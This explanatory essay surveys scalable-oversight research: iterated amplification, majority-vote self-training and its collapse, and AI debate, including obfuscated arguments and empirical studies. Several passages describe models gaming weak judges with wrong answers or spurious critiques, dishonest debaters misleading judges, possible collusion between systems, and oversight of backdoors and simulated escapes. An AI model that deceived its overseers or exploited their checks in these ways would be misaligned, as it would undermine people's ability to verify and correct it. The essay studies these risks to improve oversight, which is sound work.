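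The loop produced very strong play. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

### Iterated amplification

Many important questions have no equivalent of z. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. It would take about ten years to see how a design turned out, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh its costs against its benefits.

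Iterated amplification is a proposed training method in which a person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into subquestions. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, a step called distillation. In the next round, the person consults copies of the improved model. Paul Christiano compared the idea with AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor in a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.

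At first the model's answers are random, so it learns to answer only the questions the person can answer without help. Its answers to those questions then help the person with slightly harder ones. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and generates the training data.

The researchers tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, each of up to 64 items points to another item, and the model has to find which item it reaches after following the pointers for k steps. It can split 12 steps into six and then six more, and for 13 it adds one more.

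The model learned these tasks nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task. A short program, not a person, provided the demonstrations, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions.

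### How far the comparison with search goes

| Step | AlphaZero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast answer | Policy and value networks | The model answering alone |
| Splitting the problem | The rules list the legal moves | A person chooses subquestions |
| Answering the parts | The network evaluates later positions | Copies of the model answer |
| Combining the answers | Averages over the tree | The person's judgement |
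| Distillation | The network learns to predict π | The model learns to predict the combined answer |
| Final result | z, from the rules | None |

A full search can't miss a legal move, because the rules of chess determine all of them, but a person splitting a question about public transport into subquestions may never think to ask about maintenance. Minimax also returns the true value whenever the values it starts from are true, but a person can receive correct answers to every subquestion and still draw the wrong conclusion.

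The most important difference is that iterated amplification has no final result like the outcome of a Go game. In the comments on a 2019 repost of the essay, Charlie Steiner pointed out that someone eventually wins a game of Go, which stops the network from drifting away from reality. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this partly motivated the experiments.

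Another reader suggested that amplification is grounded too, because a person answers the lowest-level questions without help. Steiner replied that a simulated game of Go produces a winner even if both sides play at random, and that a chain of subanswers contains no such signal.

The artificial tasks did have something similar. When the program looked up where a single pointer led, it always got the correct answer instead of the model's guess. In the transport example, someone could look up current passenger numbers, but not demand in 20 years.

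Christiano left out the final result deliberately. He worries that any measurable score for a real-world goal would be imperfect, and that a system trained to maximise it would exploit the difference between the score and the goal. Amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has a score they would trust.

When there is no final result to check against, the case for trusting an amplified answer over the model's own depends on three assumptions: the parts of the problem are easier than the whole, errors on the parts don't accumulate, and the copies of the model don't all miss the same things.

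### Are the parts easier than the whole?

In chess, the positions at the end of a search are easier to judge than the original position when the line leads to something clear, such as the win of a queen, but in a quiet middlegame they are often no easier.

For other questions, Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting the work among copies of the model doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, their answer is still useful for training. Copies are also easier to organise than people, because they have no office politics and can work one after another.

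One critic doubted that this extends to problems that require new concepts. If each copy works for one day, which is long enough to learn algebra but not to understand advanced calculus, it's hard to see how the group could invent a method that depends on advanced calculus. The copies might carry out the steps of such a method without understanding them, but then none of them could tell whether they were using it well.

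Christiano replied that the disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be split up, and that experiments on simple tasks should settle it. The results on the five artificial tasks don't settle it, because the researchers chose tasks they already knew how to split.

The same critic described a Go program that plays better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Repeatedly training a fast copy to imitate the long run can't take the program past that point without outside information about who won. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects that people who thought for long enough would reach good enough answers.

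### Do errors accumulate?

If an answer depends on ten subanswers, each independently wrong 1% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the answer is wrong 9.6% of the time. If the model learns to reproduce these answers and the process repeats once, the error rate rises to 63%. Errors can also grow as minimax passes them up a tree, as in search pathology.

Christiano proposed reliability amplification to counter this. Three copies each propose an answer, discuss the proposals and vote. If the copies err independently and a wrong answer wins only when at least two of them are wrong, an error rate of ε becomes

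3ε² − 2ε³

For an error rate of 1%, this gives about 0.03%. The table applies the vote to each of the ten subanswers and assumes that distillation adds no errors.

| Initial error rate | Method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No vote | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1% | Three copies vote | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| 5% | No vote | 40% | 99% |
| 5% | Three copies vote | 7.0% | 13% |

Voting makes the process more reliable with each round if the initial error rate is below about 3.5%. Above that rate, errors still accumulate, but more slowly.

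Engineers have long used the same idea to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. John von Neumann showed that it has a limit when the component that counts the votes can also fail. If a three-way vote gives the wrong output at least one time in six, repeated voting can't make the computation reliable.

Voting on open questions is harder than voting on the output of a circuit. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where the copies choose among all 100 at random. If they can't recognise each other's answers as good, a vote can't reduce the 1% error rate. He also assumes that the copies are about equally capable, because a much cleverer copy with bad intentions could persuade the others. Criticising each other's proposals also leaves the copies less time to work on the question.

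### Do the copies share a blind spot?

Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. Identical copies of a model share its blind spots, so they tend to fail on the same questions.

Christiano calls the problem of reducing such failures security amplification. He would measure a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it fail, rather than by how often it fails on random inputs. The consistency checks on Leela support this choice, since a targeted search found large contradictions several times as often as random sampling.

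He proposed splitting up the input as well as the question, so that no copy of the model sees the whole input. Suppose a model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If separate copies handle separate words and pass on only the words' meanings, no copy ever reads the phrase.

This is less promising for a persuasive but faulty argument, because a copy must eventually judge whether the argument is sound. Splitting also makes it harder to notice dangers that depend on how the pieces fit together, such as a long ring of stones in Go. Christiano later wrote that splitting the input can't work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible. Even if it worked, it would remove only the weaknesses the model inherited from the person, not those it acquired in training.

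Christiano also paid for objections to his approach. *Prize for probable problems* lists $3,000 for a comment about security amplification and $5,000 for a post by Wei Dai and the surrounding discussion. The $5,000 was for points about how hard it is to teach a model to accept correction if it only sees small pieces of a task.

### Majority votes as labels

A simple form of amplification is easy to test with language models. The model answers the whole question many times, and the most common answer becomes the training label. The question isn't split into parts, so this doesn't test the assumption that the parts are easier than the whole. It does show what happens when a model's only teacher is the same model with more compute.

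*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times. Every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. Training on 32 of the answers then made the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers trained and tested on the same questions but never used the correct answers in training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics.

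| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On all the tests, the trained model's single answers were more accurate on average than the original model's majority vote. The model can outperform its first teacher because the method takes new votes as the model improves, much as AlphaZero's search improves along with its network. On MATH-500, the method did almost as well as training on the correct answers.

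Better mathematics may not explain all of these gains. Before training, a smaller model scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% on medium ones, so difficulty was not its main obstacle. With training, its answers to the easiest problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens (pieces of words) to about 620, with a limit of 3,072, so it may simply have learned to finish its answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites other studies that trace gains from such training to spurious rewards or to test questions already in the model's training data.

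### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers differing from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and a model answers 4 twice, 7 once and seven other numbers once each. The most common answer, 4, becomes the label. The seven other numbers correctly get 0. Only the two 4s and the 7 get the wrong reward, so 70% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

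But both rewarded answers are wrong. Whenever the label is wrong, training makes only wrong answers more likely. This is hard to see from the 92% figure because most of the correct rewards are zeros.

The way wrong answers scatter may also help explain why GPQA scores hardly moved. GPQA's questions are multiple choice, so wrong answers are spread over only a few options, and a wrong option can easily win the vote.

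Training also helped less on harder problems. On MATH-500, the smaller model gained 45 percentage points at the easiest level and 17 at the hardest. Zuo and colleagues suggest that it had too little knowledge of the harder problems to learn from its own votes.

### What more votes can't correct

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which a vote can go wrong. A small sample may miss the answer the model gives most often, or that answer may itself be wrong. They analyse questions with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability ρ each time. If ρ differs from one half by at least γ, the chance that a vote of m answers misses the model's usual answer is at most

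e^(−2mγ²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows. The exact chances of a correct majority for two questions are below.

| Chance that one answer is right | 1 vote | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 15% | 2% |

More votes make the label for the first question almost certainly right and the label for the second almost certainly wrong. If the model's usual answer is wrong on a fifth of the questions, the share of wrong labels approaches 20% as the number of votes grows. The votes alone generally can't show which labels are wrong, because a wrong answer can win by as large a majority as a right one. A longer search by a chess engine is somewhat less limited because it can reach positions the engine judges more accurately, while another vote only repeats the original question.

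The researchers' own remedy makes training more cautious when the vote is divided. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They designed it to limit the damage from small samples, but it doesn't correct confident wrong majorities.

### When self-training rewards confident error

Training a model on its own votes also changes its later votes. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 40%, and other answers 15%. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, after five rounds the model gives the wrong answer 96% of the time and the right one 3%. Someone who saw only the votes would see the model becoming more certain.

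*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that in an experiment on AIME questions, agreement among a model's answers rose much faster with majority labels than with correct ones. Accuracy levelled off around step 125, soon after agreement reached its ceiling.

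Training for longer can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on separate test questions rose and then collapsed. The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward, as the model learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. Such a jump could be used as a signal to stop training, but it appears only once the damage has begun.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that earned full reward for wrong answers because all its attempts agreed on them. After 846 steps of training on science questions, the model was asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to make a certain solution. It correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

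AlphaZero's training wouldn't reward a network for giving every position the same score, because the games would still have winners and losers.

Several methods try to prevent the collapse using only the model's own answers. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority label only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule answers out. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), TTRL-Guard checks whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. That survey notes that these safeguards reduce the problem but still tie the reward to the model's own answers. None of them would help much with a question the model confidently gets wrong from the start.

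Researchers still disagree about when training without labels works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* acknowledges this but argues that majority votes can sometimes replace verified answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds a check from outside the model, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it. A calculator would be enough to check answers to the sucrose question.

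## Debate: a weaker judge and two strong opponents

Debate is a proposal for supervising very capable AI systems on questions whose answers can't be checked by calculation. It gives the judge a second, equally capable AI system that is rewarded for pointing out errors in the first one's answer.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game:

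1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question, and each gives an answer. The answers may be the same.
2. Alice and Bob take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training should push both systems towards true answers. Once trained, either system can answer questions without a debate.

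In the debate proposal, two strong systems argue and a weaker judge decides between them. People sometimes wrongly describe this as several weak systems joining forces to check a strong one. The debaters are normally two copies of the same model, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. People also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question and then vote, but those methods have no separate judge.

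| Method | Who gives the verdict | Where the extra compute goes | What ties the verdict to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine analysis | A longer search or a different engine | Examining more positions | The rules, if the search reaches the end of the game or a tablebase; otherwise only the evaluation |
| Iterated amplification | The person who combines the subanswers | Many calls to copies of one model | The person's skill at splitting questions and combining answers |
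| Debate | A weaker judge | Two strong systems looking for arguments and flaws | The judge's ability to settle the last disputed point, if the debaters disputed the right one |
| Plain AI judge | A model that reads the answer alone | The judge's own reading | The judge's ability to recognise a correct answer |

### One line in place of a tree

Irving and colleagues compare debate with Go. If AlphaZero recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether it is good. But a second copy can play the best countermove it finds, the first can reply, and so on until the game ends and the novice counts the score. Whether the first move was right depends on the whole tree of possible games, which nobody could examine in full. A single game is evidence about the tree because each player always chose the move that looked worst for the other.

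The evidence is only as good as the players. Two copies of KataGo would probably both overlook the danger to a ring of stones, and the final score wouldn't reveal it. Like any game result, the score also doesn't show which moves were mistakes.

They also prove a formal result, in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge. H reads the question q and the statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and answers yes or no. Alice, who argues for "yes", can win if

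∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

This means that Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a further statement after each of Bob's replies, so that H ends up saying yes whatever Bob replies. This structure is minimax with two possible results.

Without help, H can answer only the questions it can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With one strong system, it can also check proposed solutions that are hard to find but easy to verify. With two debaters and a polynomial number of statements, it can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. In theory, amplification reaches the same class by repeatedly splitting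 questions instead of having debaters argue.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can manage this. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, Bob picks a half where her count is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
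| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is |

The judge adds a few small numbers and checks that 15 = 3 × 5. For primes below about a million, the debate would take 20 splits and still end with a single number.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never misapplies the test. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. In the example, Bob has to do the counting that the judge avoids in order to know which half contains the false count.

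Later theory reduced the judge's share of the work further. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. About 23 bits are enough for a calculation that a circuit of a million gates can do. The result does not limit how much work the debaters must do.

### Debating a chess move

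Suppose a judge can count pieces and recognise checkmate but can't calculate even one move ahead. The judge reads only the final position. White has a king on g1, a queen on e4, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b2, a rook on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7.

Alice claims that White wins by moving the queen to e8. Bob captures the queen with his rook, his only legal reply. If the debate stopped there, the judge would count the pieces and rule for Bob. But Alice recaptures with her rook, which is checkmate, and the judge rules for her.

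If Black's h-pawn is on h6 instead and Alice makes the same claim, Bob takes the queen, Alice's rook recaptures with check, and Black's king moves to h7. Alice then has a rook against a queen and cannot win the queen back, so the judge rightly rules for Bob.

In the first position, the exchange is also a certificate because Bob had only one legal move. When he has several, the judge has to trust that he chose the best one.

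A long win is much harder to judge this way. The longest win with queen and rook against queen takes 131 half-moves, and other positions in the same endgame are drawn. If the debate ends after 100 half-moves and both sides have played carefully, White may still be a rook ahead whether the starting position was won or drawn. A judge who counts pieces would then rule for White in either case.

Allowing 131 half-moves would solve the problem here, as long as both debaters play perfectly. In a quiet middlegame, Alice could instead name a position halfway through her plan and claim that it is already won, as she named subtotals in the prime count. But that position is often no easier to judge than the one she started from.

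Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. In the long endgame, Bob could say that 100 half-moves won't decide the game and prove it by surviving that long. The judge would then answer "unknown" instead of giving a wrong verdict. The judge's instructions have to strike a balance, because debate is useless if pleading ignorance always wins.

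### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose White has 30 legal moves in such a middlegame, and exactly one wins. Both debaters know from experience of similar positions that White is winning, but neither can find the move. Alice claims the position is a draw. She supports this with 30 subclaims, one for each move, that the move only draws, and 29 of them are true. Bob knows that one is false but has only a 1 in 30 chance of naming it correctly.

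Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020). They ran debates between people on physics questions, with human judges, and had already found rules to stop several simpler tricks. One was to make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. They countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. If the copy's explanation differs from the debater's, the judge sees the contradiction.

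Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped obfuscation. A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where it goes wrong. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process. After ten such steps, about five of the subclaims are likely to be false, and neither side may know which. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

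In Barnes and Christiano's simplest example, the dishonest debater uses the halving trick from the prime count. A quick test proves that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which could also find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because it looks so unlike the honest one. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, since honest arguments can also be long and fail if one step is wrong.

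If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking a random step finds the flaw 0.1% of the time, and it takes 950 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 100 steps are flawed, about 29 checks are enough for the same chance of finding one. Barnes and Christiano therefore trust debate for arguments short enough to check or that stay correct unless many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind, and that amplification has the same limit.

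Writing out the whole argument would avoid the guesswork. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the 30-move example, Bob loses because he has to name the false subclaim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that he only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true.

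1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until the judge can decide what is left.

Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses that amount if she doesn't. In the example, Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 29/30 chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says his number is too low, she gains 1/30 in 29 cases out of 30 and loses 29/30 in the other. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw from both players no longer helps her.

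By the general theorem, Bob can always find probabilities good enough to hold a dishonest Alice close to this, using computing comparable to hers as long as q, the number of subclaims per round, is small. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims but about 10^27 for all 30 at once, so Alice would have to split her claim into a few subclaims at a time.

An honest Alice is guaranteed an advantage only if she knows the answer to every subclaim that can come up and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of being wrong, with ρ fairly small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate ρ = 4 for the claim that most published studies find a drug works, when two thirds of them do. A claim that needs all 30 of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 30.

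The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice cannot find a stable way to split it. This is a serious limitation in chess, where one overlooked reply can spoil a combination. Even a stable argument may receive little reward, since the guaranteed amount after d levels of splitting is 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. A training method would have to detect that small signal in noisy results.

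An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

### Honest and dishonest chess advisers

Chess also offers a way to test whether a weaker player can use advice that may be dishonest. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed training two kinds of chess adviser, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose. The player wouldn't know which kind was giving the advice.

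*Deception Chess* describes a game that tried this with people. The player faced Komodo 12, a chess.com engine, with one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. Someone outside the game assigned the roles at random and told the advisers privately. One deceptive adviser later recalled suggesting a king move that the player and both other advisers immediately thought was terrible. He felt he couldn't back down, because an honest adviser wouldn't have given up the move without seeing a specific refutation.

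The advisers had to work without engines. One participant defended this rule by arguing that people who pass on an engine's move can't explain the reasoning behind it, and that explaining it to the player was the purpose of the experiment. The rule also limits what we can learn from the experiment about advisers far stronger than any human.

*AI debate* instead asked club-level readers to study a debate between a truthful and a deceptive chess "AI", both written by one person, and work out which was which without using an engine. The result depends on how well that person can argue both sides, so it can't show how often honest advice wins, and neither can a single game against Komodo.

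### When debate helps a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues ran the first machine experiment on debate, using images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the game.

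The debaters in that experiment knew something the judge didn't. The harder case is a judge who has all the information but can't make full use of it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used language models for every role and compared debate with two alternatives: the judge answering alone, and consultancy, in which a single model argued for its answer and the judge could ask questions. Debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone when nothing was hidden from the judge.

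Most users of AI systems get consultancy in practice. It did worse than debate in several studies, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultant in these studies had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed that handicap. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution it believed in, and another copy could agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

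The table gives the change from consultancy to debate in macro-F1, a score that counts the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
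| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. The gap in problem-solving doesn't explain the pattern, since it is almost the same in the first two rows. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule.

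Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the effect came from one critique. In the theory, debate's power comes from long exchanges, so these experiments support the value of a good critic more than they support the theory.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as well in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each person chose between two statements, read one exchange and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

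| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The people improved by 16 points after a debate, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time on a question where guessing would be right half the time. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Debate gave no reliable gain in most of the tests with AI judges, and adding more AI judges didn't help. In panels of similar AI judges, minorities abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

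*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can use true evidence to mislead a judge through framing. In a board game, a player's description of the position doesn't affect whether it is checkmate.

### The capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap between overseer and system grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games against each other and gave each model separate Elo ratings as overseer and as opponent. They measured general capability with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. A 400-point lead in that ranking means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

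In debate, judges improved with general capability, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On one of the four question sets, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ratings changed much with capability.

The researchers then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger when oversight can proceed in steps, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. With the best number of steps, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI system. All four rates are lower for stronger systems.

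Debate's lead over the other games is probably smaller than it looks. A judge who guessed at random between two sides would be right half the time, whereas a villager in Mafia has several suspects to choose from. The experiment also assumed that the debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Training with debate

Most of these studies tested debate on finished models, although Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a short critique, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The same model learned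 both roles. In these runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

| What the reward depends on | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, reading the solution and the critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the plain judge and the correct answers, but that is only two percentage points. More importantly, debate kept the model's accuracy close to its peak through many further steps of training. With the plain judge, accuracy fell after the peak even as rewards kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. On a real task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training with the plain judge.

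A weaker judge sped up this exploitation, but letting Alice answer the critique offset this effect. An extra round can therefore help in training, even though rebuttals added nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

Bob can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to this unless something restrains the players. Limits of up to 150 words restrained their critic, but also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped the judge.
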